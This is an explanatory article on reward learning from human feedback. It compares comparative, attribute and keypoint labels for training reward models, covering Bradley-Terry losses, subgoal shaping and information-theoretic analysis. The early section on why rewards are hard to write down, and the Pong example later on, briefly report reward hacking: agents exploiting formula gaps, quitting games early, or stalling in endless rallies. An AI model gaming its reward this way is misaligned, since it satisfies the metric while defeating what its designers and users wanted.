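# Comparative, attribute and keypoint feedback for reward learning: cost, information and usefulness

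## What annotators are asked, and how comparisons train a reward model

In reward learning, a program infers an objective from people's judgements of behaviour and then trains an agent to pursue it. Reward learning is part of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, receives a number called the reward after each step it takes. Training changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Usually a designer writes the rule that produces the reward, which works well when success is easy to measure, like the score in a video game, but often works badly when it is not.

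Several kinds of human feedback can replace the written rule. In comparative feedback, an annotator judges which of two behaviours is better overall, or says that they are equal. In attribute feedback, the annotator judges a named property of behaviour, such as speed or softness, separately from overall quality. In keypoint feedback, the annotator marks the moments that he or she considers important for the task.

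### Why not write the reward down?

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) wrote a reward for simulated driving while building *Uni-RLHF*, a platform for collecting human feedback. After several rounds of adjustment, the reward had eight components, including 20 points for reaching the goal, minus 40 for a collision, minus 6 for leaving the road and minus 0.3 for every tenth of a second that passes. The penalty for a collision therefore equals the penalty for about thirteen seconds of delay. Drivers probably wouldn't describe the tradeoff that way, but a formula has to set some exchange rate, and the effects of a given rate are hard to predict.

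Agents also exploit gaps in such formulas, scoring well without doing what the designer meant. This is called reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases of it, including agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

Demonstrating the task to the agent is another option, but it requires someone who can perform the task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that few people can steer a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own. But people can often still recognise good walking, and reward learning relies on that ability.

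### A robot, a maze and a reward model

When a simulated two-legged robot has to walk to the right, its policy is the rule that chooses the forces to apply, based on the positions and speeds of its joints. A segment is a short stretch of the robot's behaviour, which an annotator sees as a clip. The reward model is a learned function, normally a neural network, that scores behaviour step by step and stands in for the intended objective during training. If an ant-like robot has to find a red target in a maze instead, the policy moves its legs, a segment shows it going a little way down a corridor, and a good reward model gives higher scores to steps that bring it nearer the target.

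Training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for annotators to watch and reward themselves. The reward model extends a few of their judgements to everything they never saw. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions. While the policy learned from the current reward model, people compared pairs of segments from its recent behaviour, and the program refitted the reward model to all the comparisons gathered so far. Yuan and colleagues worked mostly from stored recordings. They fitted the reward model first, scored the recordings with it, and then trained a policy.

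### Three questions about the same clips

Suppose an annotator sees two clips of the walking robot. In clip A, the robot covers more ground but lurches on one leg. In clip B, it is slower but steady.

Yuan and colleagues told their annotators to prefer a robot that walks normally over one that walks abnormally or is about to fall, even if the second has gone farther. If both walk normally, the one that goes farther is better. If both stumble, the better one is the robot that stays upright longer or gets farther, and annotators may answer "equal" if these rules don't decide it. For the ant in the maze, walking normally beats falling, stopping or heading the wrong way, and between two normal walkers the one closer to the target wins. The instructions therefore already contain much of the objective, but annotators may not be able to see all of it. The criteria include low energy use, which is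 hard to judge from a clip, and Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty on large joint forces from their own robot tasks because a human supervisor could not see those forces.

Annotators can also compare two clips on one attribute at a time, such as which is faster or more human-like. For a similar walker, Yuan and colleagues defined five attributes: speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and "humanness". An annotator might pick clip A for speed and stride, and clip B for torso height and humanness. These answers don't determine which clip is better overall, so someone who wants a sprinter and someone who wants a natural gait could use the same labels. This is the main reason for collecting them.

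*Which moments matter?* Annotators need only one clip to answer this. In the *Uni-RLHF* example, an agent in a maze must pick up a key and unlock a door before it can reach its goal, and the annotator marks the time steps where it picks up the key and unlocks the door. In clip A of the walker, an annotator might mark the time step at which the second foot fails to come down.

The table shows these answers as the platform stores them. The marked steps and the rating are invented for illustration, and the rating is included for contrast.

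| Feedback | Question | Stored label |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Is A or B better overall? | (0, 1), meaning B |
| Attribute | Which shows more speed, stride, leg preference, torso height, humanness? | (1, 0), (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1), (0, 1) |
| Keypoint | Which time steps of A matter? | {14, 31} |
| Rating | How good is B on its own, from 0 to 2? | 2 |

Each pair of numbers divides one unit of preference between A and B, so a tie is (0.5, 0.5). The numbers can also show degrees of preference, so (0.75, 0.25) would mean that A is somewhat better. Christiano and colleagues offered a separate answer for clips that the annotator could not compare, and dropped those pairs from the data. Yuan and colleagues let undecided annotators choose "equal", so in their data the same label can mean "these are equally good" or "I can't tell". Training on a tie pulls the two scores together even when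 the annotator meant "I can't tell", which dropping the pair avoids.

### Ratings, demonstrations and corrections

Other kinds of feedback are similar to these, and studies often mix them. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and identifies nine dimensions along which feedback varies. These include whether a person judges a behaviour on its own or relative to others, whether the feedback concerns a whole behaviour or one feature of it, and whether the person is evaluating, instructing or describing.

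A rating is an absolute score for a single behaviour. Like a comparison, it evaluates the behaviour, but the annotator has to keep the scale in mind. In a demonstration the person performs the task, and in a correction they change something the agent has just done. Both instruct the agent, and both require the person to be able to produce better behaviour as well as recognise it. Attribute feedback, in the form used above, is relative like a comparison, but it concerns a feature of the behaviour and mostly describes it rather than evaluating it.

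Keypoint marks are closest to what Kaufmann and colleagues call importance labels, which identify the parts of an observation that matter for the objective. Their survey treats these labels as supplementary: they can help a reward model that has another source of judgements, but cannot train one alone. In the example, a mark on step 14 shows that something there matters, but not whether it was good or bad. Some researchers have annotators mark where an agent makes progress or slips back. Those marks do include a judgement, so they are closer to comparisons between moments. Attribute and keypoint labels therefore need their own training methods, whereas a comparison can go into a reward model almost directly.

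### From comparisons to scores

The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one item is preferred. Let R(A) be the score of clip A, which is the sum of the reward model's scores for all its steps, and R(B) the same for clip B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

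Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the answers that people gave. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. If the stored label is (y_A, y_B), the loss for one pair is

loss = −[ y_A · ln P(A preferred to B) + y_B · ln P(B preferred to A) ].

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 3 and clip B a total of 2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other, and eventually past each other, much harder than it would have pushed them apart if the annotator had chosen A. A tie gives a loss of 0.81, which would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if the two scores were equal.

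In this formula, only the difference between the scores counts, so scores of 103 and 102 would have given the same result. The zero point of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of zero before training the policy. The label also constrains only the sum over each clip, so the reward model has to learn from many overlapping comparisons which step earned the points. The sum weights every step equally, which assumes that the annotator doesn't care when in the clip something happens.

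Under the formula, mistakes also become vanishingly rare as the difference in quality grows. But people misclick and look away even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. In the example, this lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.71. The effect is larger at the extremes, where the predicted probability can never exceed 0.95, so one careless answer about an obvious pair cannot dominate the fit.

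### How comparison became the usual choice

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952 as a statistical method for ranking items from paired comparisons, long before anyone used it to train agents. In 2011 two groups, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from qualitative judgements instead of numerical rewards. The early tasks were small, but Christiano and colleagues later extended the approach to deep neural networks. In their best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. They chose comparisons over scores because people found comparisons easier to give consistently, but they did not test attribute or keypoint labels. Language model developers later adopted the same method, and comparisons became the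 default without having been shown to work better than attribute or keypoint feedback. By the time of their survey, Metz and colleagues could remark that many people treat reinforcement learning from human feedback and learning from pairwise preferences as the same thing.

### Cost, information and usefulness

To compare these kinds of feedback, one has to decide what to measure. There are at least three possible measures, and they are not always correlated.

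Cost here means the human effort needed to produce a set of labels. Part of it is the time each label takes. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds on average to compare two clips of one to two seconds each, and the researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of work, or 36 dollars at the US minimum wage. Annotators also need training. Yuan and colleagues gave their crowd workers five worked examples with explanations for every task, and asked those who judged video games to play for at least ten minutes first. Researchers also have one-off work to do before labelling starts: choosing and defining the attributes, writing instructions, building the interface, and having experts label a small set against which to check everyone else's labels. Metz and colleagues use "ease" for a similar idea, meaning the mental effort, time and knowledge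 that giving feedback requires.

The number of labels can be a poor measure of annotator effort. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time, because they showed annotators short clips rather than the whole runs used in the earlier work. The same problem arises with attribute feedback. Comparing one pair of clips on five attributes yields five labels and takes five judgments, but the annotator has to watch the clips only once.

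A label gives information about the intended objective by ruling out alternatives. When the annotator prefers steady clip B to fast clip A, objectives that reward only distance become unlikely. Many others remain possible, since the annotator may have cared about posture, symmetry between the legs, or the risk of a fall a second later. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this a weakness of comparisons, because each label conveys little and the reward model can credit the wrong feature. An attribute label can separate speed from posture, but it rules out no objectives unless the user also indicates what they want. How much a label reveals also depends on clip length. Christiano and colleagues found longer clips more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame.

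Usefulness is how well the trained agent does what people wanted. If a task has a hand-written reward, researchers can hide it during training and use it afterwards to score the agent. Otherwise, people have to watch the agent and judge its behaviour. Information does not guarantee usefulness, because a reward model can fit all its labels and still fail on behaviour that none of them covered. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong when they collected labels only at the start of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

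A fair test of two kinds of feedback would therefore train agents on the same task, using labels that took the same human effort, and compare how the agents behave. Such tests are uncommon. *Uni-RLHF* supports five kinds of feedback on one platform, but Yuan and colleagues left comparing them to future work.

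## How attribute and keypoint labels become a training signal

Comparisons can be used almost directly to train a reward model, but attribute and keypoint labels can't. Attribute methods add a stage in which a program derives preferences from the labels and what a user wants, while keypoint methods often leave the reward unchanged and help the agent in some other way.

### Measuring an attribute

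Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, wanted people to be able to ask a household robot for softer or smaller steps, for instance at night, without writing a reward function. In their method, the agent's builders label clips once, one attribute at a time. Users later adjust the agent's behaviour through those attributes, so one round of labelling serves many users.

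The builders' labels train a strength estimator, a neural network that scores how much of an attribute a clip shows. Its design is close to that of an ordinary reward model. The network takes one state of the agent, such as the positions and speeds of its joints, together with a code for the attribute, and returns a number. The code can be the attribute's position in a list or a numerical encoding of a phrase like "softness of movement", so one network can serve every attribute. Adding up the numbers over clip A gives S(A), the strength of, say, speed in that clip. Training fits these strengths to the annotators' answers through the Bradley-Terry model, just as it fits a reward model's scores to comparisons.

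Annotators only put clips in order, but the estimator gives each clip a numerical strength for the attribute, and later stages depend on those numbers. The spacing between them is partly an artefact of training. If all the answers about speed are consistent with one another, the loss keeps falling as the strengths move apart. Guan and colleagues clip the strengths to between −20 and 20 for numerical stability. On their own tasks, the strengths rose with a programmed measure of each attribute, sometimes almost linearly. This is harder to check for an attribute like "humanness", which has no obvious programmed measure.

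### Letting a target decide

A trained estimator can describe any segment by an attribute vector, which lists how strongly the segment shows each attribute. A target attribute vector represents what the user wants. Of two segments, the one whose vector is closer to the target in Euclidean distance counts as better.

Suppose two segments of the walking robot differ in speed and torso height, each scored from 0 to 1. Segment A has speed 0.9 and height 0.4, and segment B has speed 0.6 and height 0.9. One user wants a fast robot with medium torso height, and sets the target at (1.0, 0.5). For this user, A's distance from the target is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14 and B's is √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57. Another user wants a tall robot at medium speed, so this user's target is (0.5, 1.0).

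| Target (speed, height) | Distance of A | Distance of B | Artificial preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | 0.14 | 0.57 | A |
| (0.5, 1.0) | 0.72 | 0.14 | B |

The annotator said only that A is faster and B is taller, and both users can accept those labels. With comparative feedback, someone would have to judge the pair twice, once for each user's idea of good walking.

Some targets are almost equally far from both segments. For the target (0.75, 0.65), A and B are both 0.29 away, so a small error in the estimator would decide the label. Guan and colleagues therefore record a preference only when the distances differ by more than a small margin. Yuan and colleagues, who adapted the method for *Uni-RLHF*, use no margin and label the first segment as preferred when the distances are exactly equal.

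A program can generate a great many artificial preferences without taking any human time. Guan and colleagues draw three clips at random, take the attribute vector of the first as the target, and label the other two by their distance from it. The roughly 200 labelled clips they needed for two attributes would allow about 3.9 million such comparisons. Because the targets come from real clips, the reward model trains only on combinations of attribute strengths that appear in some clip.

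These preferences train a reward model just as human comparisons would, except that the model also takes the target as input. The score it gives a state therefore depends on the target. For example, a state in which the robot crouches and runs should score high under the target (1.0, 0.5) and low under (0.5, 1.0).

Using the distance itself as the reward would give the agent only one number, at the end of the segment, and little indication of which steps had helped, because the distance can't be computed until the segment is complete. Guan and colleagues note that such a reward is usually hard to optimise. They also considered training a policy directly from the attribute vectors, but preferred a reward model partly because it can be used with other optimisation methods too. The reward model is harder to learn than the estimator, because it needs a new ordering for every target, while the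 estimator needs only one per attribute. When they tested the method, the reward model was the main cause of failures.

### Choosing a target and changing it

The original system uses a binary search to find the attribute strength a user wants, because few users could name a number such as a softness of −1.5. The search starts from the lowest and highest strengths in the recorded data, and the agent shows the behaviour for the value halfway between. If the user asks for more, the search discards the lower half, and the agent shows the behaviour for the middle of the upper half. Four answers narrow the search to a sixteenth of the attribute's range, but a mistaken answer discards the half that contains the target.

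Yuan and colleagues rescale each attribute so that the weakest segment gets 0 and the strongest gets 1, and they set the targets directly on that scale. Without rescaling, an attribute whose strengths spread widely would dominate the distance. Rescaling gives all five of their walking attributes the same range, so a full unit of speed counts as much as a full unit of torso height. The user can't give one attribute more weight than another, with or without rescaling. A target of 0.5 also means halfway between the extremes of one data set, so a single very fast segment would change the speed that 0.5 stands for.

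In *Uni-RLHF*, the policy also receives the target, as does the value network, which predicts future reward during training. Training pairs each recording with its own measured attribute strengths. This produces a single policy for many targets, which can change its gait mid-run when someone changes the target values. In Guan and colleagues' procedure, the agent updates its policy after each answer from the user.

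The distance measures only attributes that someone has named and labelled. Yuan and colleagues set humanness to 1.0 in three targets, for more speed, a longer stride and a higher torso. If they had left it out, a robot could have matched the requested speed with a very odd gait and not been penalised for it.

### Small edits instead of targets

Every new attribute makes the target vector longer, so the builders have to retrain the reward model. Guan and colleagues therefore propose a second method, which needs neither a strength estimator nor a target. The user watches a behaviour, the anchor, and asks for more or less of one attribute. The reward model takes the anchor, the attribute and the direction as inputs. It should give a high total reward to a segment that makes a small but noticeable change in the requested direction and leaves everything else as it was. Because the model handles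 one attribute at a time, adding attributes doesn't change the size of its input.

This model trains on pairs, each made up of an anchor and a successful edit of it. It learns to score each edit higher than segments drawn at random from the data, again using the Bradley-Terry formula.

Such pairs are hard to find. Suppose segment A, with speed 0.9 and height 0.4, is the anchor and the user wants a taller gait. A segment with speed 0.9 and height 0.5 would be a good edit. Segment B is far too tall and much slower, so it can't serve as the edit, although it was good for training the strength estimator. Suitable pairs become much rarer as the number of attributes grows. If each of five attributes had ten equally common levels that varied independently, two random segments would agree on the four unmentioned attributes in only one of every 10,000 pairs on average.

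Builders also have to decide how large the smallest noticeable change is, and two builders may well disagree. Guan and colleagues generated their clips with programmed motions and specially designed rewards, so they could control the attributes in a way that someone working from ordinary recordings could not. The method also approaches a distant target slowly, because each answer moves the behaviour by one small step, whereas the binary search would halve the range.

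### Keypoints as subgoals

For keypoint feedback, Yuan and colleagues asked annotators to watch clips of an agent in a maze and mark turns and other important movements. Annotators could skip clips they thought unhelpful. The marks are used to train a predictor, a network that takes the agent's current state and outputs the nearest marked state. The policy then receives both the current state and the prediction, and the value network also receives the prediction. The predicted state serves as a subgoal that is closer than the final target.

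Let g(s) be the prediction for state s, and k(s) the nearest marked state. The predictor should learn to make this as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖g(s) − k(s)‖

The double bars stand for the distance between the two states. Yuan and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign, which, taken literally, would push the predictions as far as possible from the marked states. The sign is probably left over from the cross-entropy losses in the same paper, where it is correct because the logarithm of a probability is negative.

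The word "nearest" is a more serious problem. Suppose an annotator marks frames 40 and 90 of a clip. At frame 60, the nearest keypoint in time is frame 40, which the agent has already passed. The predictor therefore learns to point backwards from frame 41 to frame 64, and again from frame 91 to the end of the clip. "Nearest" could also mean nearest in space, but that doesn't help much, since a keypoint just behind the agent is also near in space, and in a maze the nearest one may be on the other side of a wall. Using the *next* keypoint would give frame 90 at frame 60, as one would expect of a subgoal.

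The predictor also takes only the current state as input. If one recording passes through a corridor before turning left, and another passes through it before turning right, the same state has two correct answers. A prediction fitted to both may lie between them, possibly inside a wall.

Agents with the predictor still did better in the maze trials than agents without it. A plausible reason is that the policy does not have to go to the predicted state. During training it can learn to use the extra input in whatever way brings more reward, and even a prediction of a place the agent has just left may help indicate where the agent is.

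### Guiding a policy and learning a reward

In this method, the reward comes only from the maze task, and no reward model is trained on the keypoints. They guide the policy without changing what counts as success. The keypoint prediction depends only on the state, which the policy already has, so it gives the policy no new information while it acts. It does reduce some of what the policy must learn from rare rewards about which places matter.

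A reward model learned from comparisons can replace a missing reward and train a second agent with a different kind of policy. A keypoint predictor can do neither, and it is useful only after someone has defined success by other means.

Incorrect keypoints may do less harm, though, when they guide the policy than when they train a reward model. If annotators mark the wrong corner, an agent that is rewarded at the exit can learn to ignore that subgoal, but an agent whose reward model gives reward for being in that corner will go there and stay.

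The attribute method also gives the policy an extra input, the target vector. Changing this vector changes the reward, whereas moving a keypoint does not. When a user asks for a taller gait, for example, the agent is rewarded for walking taller.

### Putting marks into the reward model

Marks could also help a reward model learn which steps earned the reward, which comparisons don't show. To address this, *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects reasons along with the preferences and trains the reward model to predict both.

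Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, uses marked time steps for the same purpose. The annotator chooses the better of two segments and then marks the steps in both that were important for the choice. Meanwhile a program works out which steps the reward model depends on. It adds small random changes to the states and actions, measures how strongly the predicted reward responds at each step, and adds up the size of the responses. Researchers call this sensitivity saliency. One extra term in the loss pushes saliency up at marked steps and down at unmarked ones. Another keeps saliency low overall, on the assumption that people mark few steps:

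loss = comparison loss + 0.25 × marking loss + 0.23 × sparsity loss

In this scheme, marking a step makes the reward model more sensitive to what happens there, and the comparisons determine whether that raises or lowers the reward. An annotator can therefore mark a stumble as well as a good landing. Karalus tested this only with simulated annotators, and with error-free labels the gain was clear in one of three robot tasks.

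If people also say whether a moment was good or bad, the reward model can use that more directly. Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, add two terms to the loss, one meant to raise the predicted reward over good stretches of a segment and one meant to lower it over bad ones. (Here too, the printed signs are reversed for a loss that training minimises.) Participants could explain a preference in writing, and a language model picked out the features they mentioned, whether they approved, and whether each feature's value was high or low. If someone liked that the robot had kept well away from people, a search found the stretch of the preferred segment where it was farthest from them. Typing a sentence may be easier than finding the right frame by hand, but the search works only for features that a program can already measure.

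### Paying the agent for reaching marks

A program can also reward the agent when it reaches a marked state. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) asked ten people to place two subgoals each on the maps of two navigation tasks, and five others to describe how they would teach a robot arm to pick up an object. None of them marked frames in a clip, but the result is similar because they also produced a short, ordered list of important states.

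Their payments follow a rule known as potential-based shaping. Each situation gets a number, its potential, and at every step the agent receives

payment = γ × (potential after the step) − (potential before the step)

on top of the task's own reward. The discount γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Okudo and Yamada set the potential to a constant, η, times the number of subgoals reached so far, and count each subgoal once. In a grid of four rooms they used γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01. The agent there receives 0.0099 on reaching the first subgoal, and then loses 0.0001 at every step until it reaches the second.

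Over a long run the gains and losses cancel, whichever route the agent takes. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022) explains that in the discounted sum of the payments, every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting potential remains. The payments therefore give the agent an early sign of progress without changing which policy is best for the original task. Some training algorithms benefit little from this because they update the policy from the discounted sum of all rewards, where the payments have already cancelled.

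The same cancellation means that these added rewards can't define an objective. If the task had no reward of its own, every policy would receive the same total from them, and the agent would have no reason to prefer any policy. The marks now change the reward, but they still only help the agent reach a goal set elsewhere more quickly, as the subgoals in *Uni-RLHF* do.

A small change to the rule can make an agent learn more slowly than it would with no extra reward. Okudo and Yamada also tried a version in which only the subgoal state itself had a positive potential. In the four-room grid, the agent then gained 0.0099 on reaching the subgoal and lost 0.01 as soon as it moved on. It took 376 episodes on average before it could finish in under 50 steps, compared with 54 for an agent with no extra reward. With the cumulative rule it took 36, although the difference between 36 and 54 was not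 statistically significant.

In the grid, the human subgoals also did not do much better than random ones, which took 38 episodes. Okudo and Yamada attribute this to the layout, since about 65% of the randomly chosen states already lay on an optimal route. None of the random states did in the robot arm task, and the human subgoals helped much more there. The arm reached a 60% success rate after an average of 75 rounds of training with human subgoals, compared with 175 with random ones. Marking states seems to help more when useful states are hard to find by chance.

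The method was also sensitive to η, and a bad choice could slow learning. The best value in both navigation tasks was a hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal. *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (2021), which also takes subgoals from people, avoids a fixed value by learning the potential during training.

*SutureFormer* (2026) learns the movements of surgical suturing from points marked along a path. Annotators mark the correct position by hand in a few frames, and a program fills in the positions between them. The reward depends on how closely the agent follows this path. Hand-annotated frames have full weight, frames farther from an annotation have less, and the last step gets an additional term for ending in the right place. Unlike rewards that cancel out, this reward can define the task, because the designers want the agent to follow the path. It would suit a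 maze less well, because a straight line between two marked positions may run through a wall.

### Finding the important moments without people

Programs can also pick out key frames in place of annotators. In *Keyframe-Guided Structured Rewards for Reinforcement Learning in Long-Horizon Laboratory Robotics* (2026), a program picks six keyframes from expert demonstrations based on how sharply the camera images change. The robot then earns reward, stage by stage, for matching predicted keyframes. *LaGEA* (2025) picks key frames based on how the image's similarity to the goal changes over time, and concentrates an added reward around them.

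Other methods work inside the reward model. *Preference Transformer* (2023) learns a weight for every time step from comparisons alone, and in its example videos the weights agree well with what people consider important. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) assumes that the important states are those that best predict what happens next, and uses them to divide a segment's reward among its steps.

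Marking keypoints is worth an annotator's time only if agents trained with the marks also outperform agents trained with these methods. Yuan and colleagues compared their keypoint agents only with agents that had no keypoints.

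## Theory: what each kind of label can reveal about the objective

The number of different answers an annotator could give limits how much information, measured in bits, a single label can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit if both answers are equally likely, and a choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits.

### Counting the possible answers

An annotator who compares two clips and can call a tie has three possible answers. Judging the same pair on five attributes, again with ties, allows 3⁵ = 243 combinations of answers. Marking four frames in a 200-frame clip allows almost 65 million possible selections.

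| Label | Possible answers | Maximum in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison, ties allowed | 3 | 1.58 |
| Five attribute judgements, ties allowed | 243 | 7.9 |
| Four marks among 200 frames | 64,684,950 | 26 |
| Four marks among 20 positions | 4,845 | 12 |

The 26 bits are an overestimate because people don't mark a turn in a maze to the exact frame. If marks a few frames apart mean the same thing, the clip may have only 20 distinguishable positions, which reduces the capacity to about 12 bits. That is still more than seven times the capacity of a comparison.

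But capacity covers everything an answer could convey, including the annotator's slips. Reward learning needs only the part that concerns the objective, which is often much smaller. Take a two-way choice without ties, where both answers are equally likely beforehand and the annotator is right 90% of the time. The answer carries

1 + 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 = 0.53 bits.

One wrong answer in ten removes almost half the information, because the wrong answers look the same as the right ones. If the annotator is right 73% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for two clips whose scores differ by 1, the choice carries only 0.16 bits.

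Labels can also contain overlapping information. If the faster of two walking robots has the longer stride in nine pairs out of ten, an annotator who has already said which robot is faster adds only 0.47 bits by saying which has the longer stride, even without any errors. Five attributes that rise and fall together may therefore provide little more information than one. Similarly, once annotators have marked the moment of picking up the key in a few clips, marking it in the next fifty adds very little.

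### What the labels are about

The three kinds of label also concern different unknowns. Consider an objective that adds up speed and torso height, each multiplied by a weight:

score = w₁ × speed + w₂ × height

Segment A from the earlier example has speed 0.9 and height 0.4, and segment B has speed 0.6 and height 0.9. If an annotator prefers B, then 0.6w₁ + 0.9w₂ is larger than 0.9w₁ + 0.4w₂, so the weight on speed is less than 1.67 times the weight on height. If the same annotator then prefers a segment with speed 0.8 and height 0.5 to one with speed 0.5 and height 0.8, the weight on speed must be larger than the weight on height. Together, the two answers place the ratio w₁/w₂ between 1 and 1.67. Comparisons thus give information about the overall tradeoff between attributes, which is the part of the objective that a designer finds hardest to write down.

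Attribute labels on A and B give no information about w₁ and w₂. The program uses them to learn to recognise speed and height, and the target attribute vector then specifies what the user wants. In Guan and colleagues' binary search, the four answers that narrow one attribute to a sixteenth of its range give at most four bits of information about the objective.

A reward model that starts from raw joint positions has to learn from comparisons both how to recognize speed and how much speed matters.

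Keypoints show *when* something matters. Marking the key and the door in a maze rules out objectives that ignore both, but doesn't show how much delay the key is worth or whether a collision on the way would outweigh it. If a single frame out of 200 decided which clip the annotator preferred, finding that frame takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, or at least eight error-free yes-or-no answers. One mark could identify the frame and save those comparisons, which makes it attractive to collect marks together with preferences, as Karalus did.

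### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single formula for many kinds of feedback. Whatever people do to guide a robot, they choose one option from a set, and they are more likely to choose options that lead to behaviour with a high reward. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ that the person could have chosen. The grounding function ψ translates an option into robot behaviour, and r is the reward of that behaviour under the person's own objective. The rationality parameter β describes how reliably the person's choices follow that objective.

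With two clips and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. If the clips' scores differ by 1, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring clip is 73% at β = 1, 95% at β = 3 and 55% at β = 0.2. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that people settle for options that are good enough. For any given average shortfall from the best option, the formula gives the distribution of choices that adds no other assumptions about the person.

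The options a person chose from are often hidden. Someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing instead, so the program can treat the act as a comparison in which the robot standing still for the rest of the run beats what it was about to do. In another example, a robot must cross a room with a rug. A person who prefers a path around the rug to one across it rules out objectives in which walking on the rug is good. But both paths end at the goal, so this preference reveals nothing about the goal. Demonstrating the path would also reveal something about the goal, because the person could have gone anywhere and chose to finish there.

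Jeon and colleagues only suggest something like keypoint feedback. In their hypothetical "credit assignment" label, a person picks the stretch of a given length that earned the most reward. A clip of 200 frames has 191 stretches of ten frames, and the formula gives the probability of picking each one. Keypoints differ because an annotator may also mark an important mistake, such as a stumble, and a program that treated the mark as "the best moment" would reward stumbling.

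Attribute labels don't fit the formula as it stands, because an annotator who picks the faster clip is maximising speed, not the reward. Replacing r with the strength of the attribute solves this, and Guan and colleagues train their strength estimator this way. The formula then describes what the annotator knows about speed and doesn't cover what anyone wants.

### Choosing the next question

The formula also gives a way to decide which kind of feedback to request. Before asking, the program works out the information gain of each kind, meaning the expected fall in its uncertainty about the objective after one more label:

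gain = average of log₂ [ P(c given r) / P(c) ]

The average is over all the objectives r the program has not ruled out and all the answers c the person might give. P(c) is the probability of answer c before the program knows which objective is right. The gain is high when each objective makes one answer very likely and that answer differs between objectives.

For example, a program might have narrowed the objective to two equally likely candidates, one rewarding distance and the other posture. It can show the annotator a fast, lurching clip and a slow, steady one. If the annotator's choice matches their objective 90% of the time, the answer provides 0.53 bits of information about which candidate is right. If one clip is both faster and steadier, the answer provides no information, because both candidates predict the same choice.

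"Which clip is faster?" also has a gain of zero in this example. Applied literally, the rule would never select an attribute label unless the program also counted its uncertainty about what speed looks like. A keypoint could have some gain, since an annotator who marks the stumble is more likely to care about posture. The size of that gain depends on how well the program can predict where each type of annotator would put marks, which requires a model of marking behaviour.

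Jeon and colleagues note that the rule could account for what each kind of feedback requires, such as human time. One way would be to divide the information gain by the seconds each label takes. At four seconds per comparison, within the range that Christiano and colleagues measured, 0.53 bits per answer comes to about 8 bits a minute. A demonstration that took a minute would have to provide at least 8 bits to be worth requesting instead.

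The experiment measured the number of questions rather than the time they took. It used eight simulated grid worlds, four for asking questions and four for testing, with rewards that depended on the red, green and blue values of the squares. The simulated person never made a mistake. Over ten questions, demonstrations narrowed the set of possible rewards quickly and then levelled off, whereas comparisons narrowed it more slowly but eventually further. A program that could request either kind learned a more accurate reward than one limited to demonstrations, and needed fewer questions than one limited to comparisons. It did best with demonstrations first and comparisons later.

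This order makes sense if the person never errs. A demonstration picks out the best of all available paths, which excludes many objectives at once. After a few demonstrations, the remaining objectives mostly agree on the best paths, and only a comparison can show which of two paths is better when neither is the best. The selection procedure also slightly favoured demonstrations, because it scored them by the average size of the set of objectives they would leave, but scored comparisons by whichever answer would leave the larger set.

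### When the program misjudges the annotator

These calculations all depend on β, which many researchers set to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested what happens when the assumed value is wrong. In their main simulations, the program had to infer how much reward the person attached to each of four tile colours on a ten-by-ten grid.

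Overestimating an annotator's reliability did more harm than underestimating it. If an annotator mistakenly picks a clip whose true score is lower by 1, the true objective gives that answer a probability of 0.27 at β = 1, but only 0.007 at β = 5. A program that assumes β = 5 will therefore treat one careless click as strong evidence against the true objective. If the assumed β is too low, the program learns more cautiously, but correct answers still move it towards the true objective. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever positive β the program assumes. In their simulations, underestimating β barely affected how well the agent behaved, although it made the inferred rewards for the colours less accurate.

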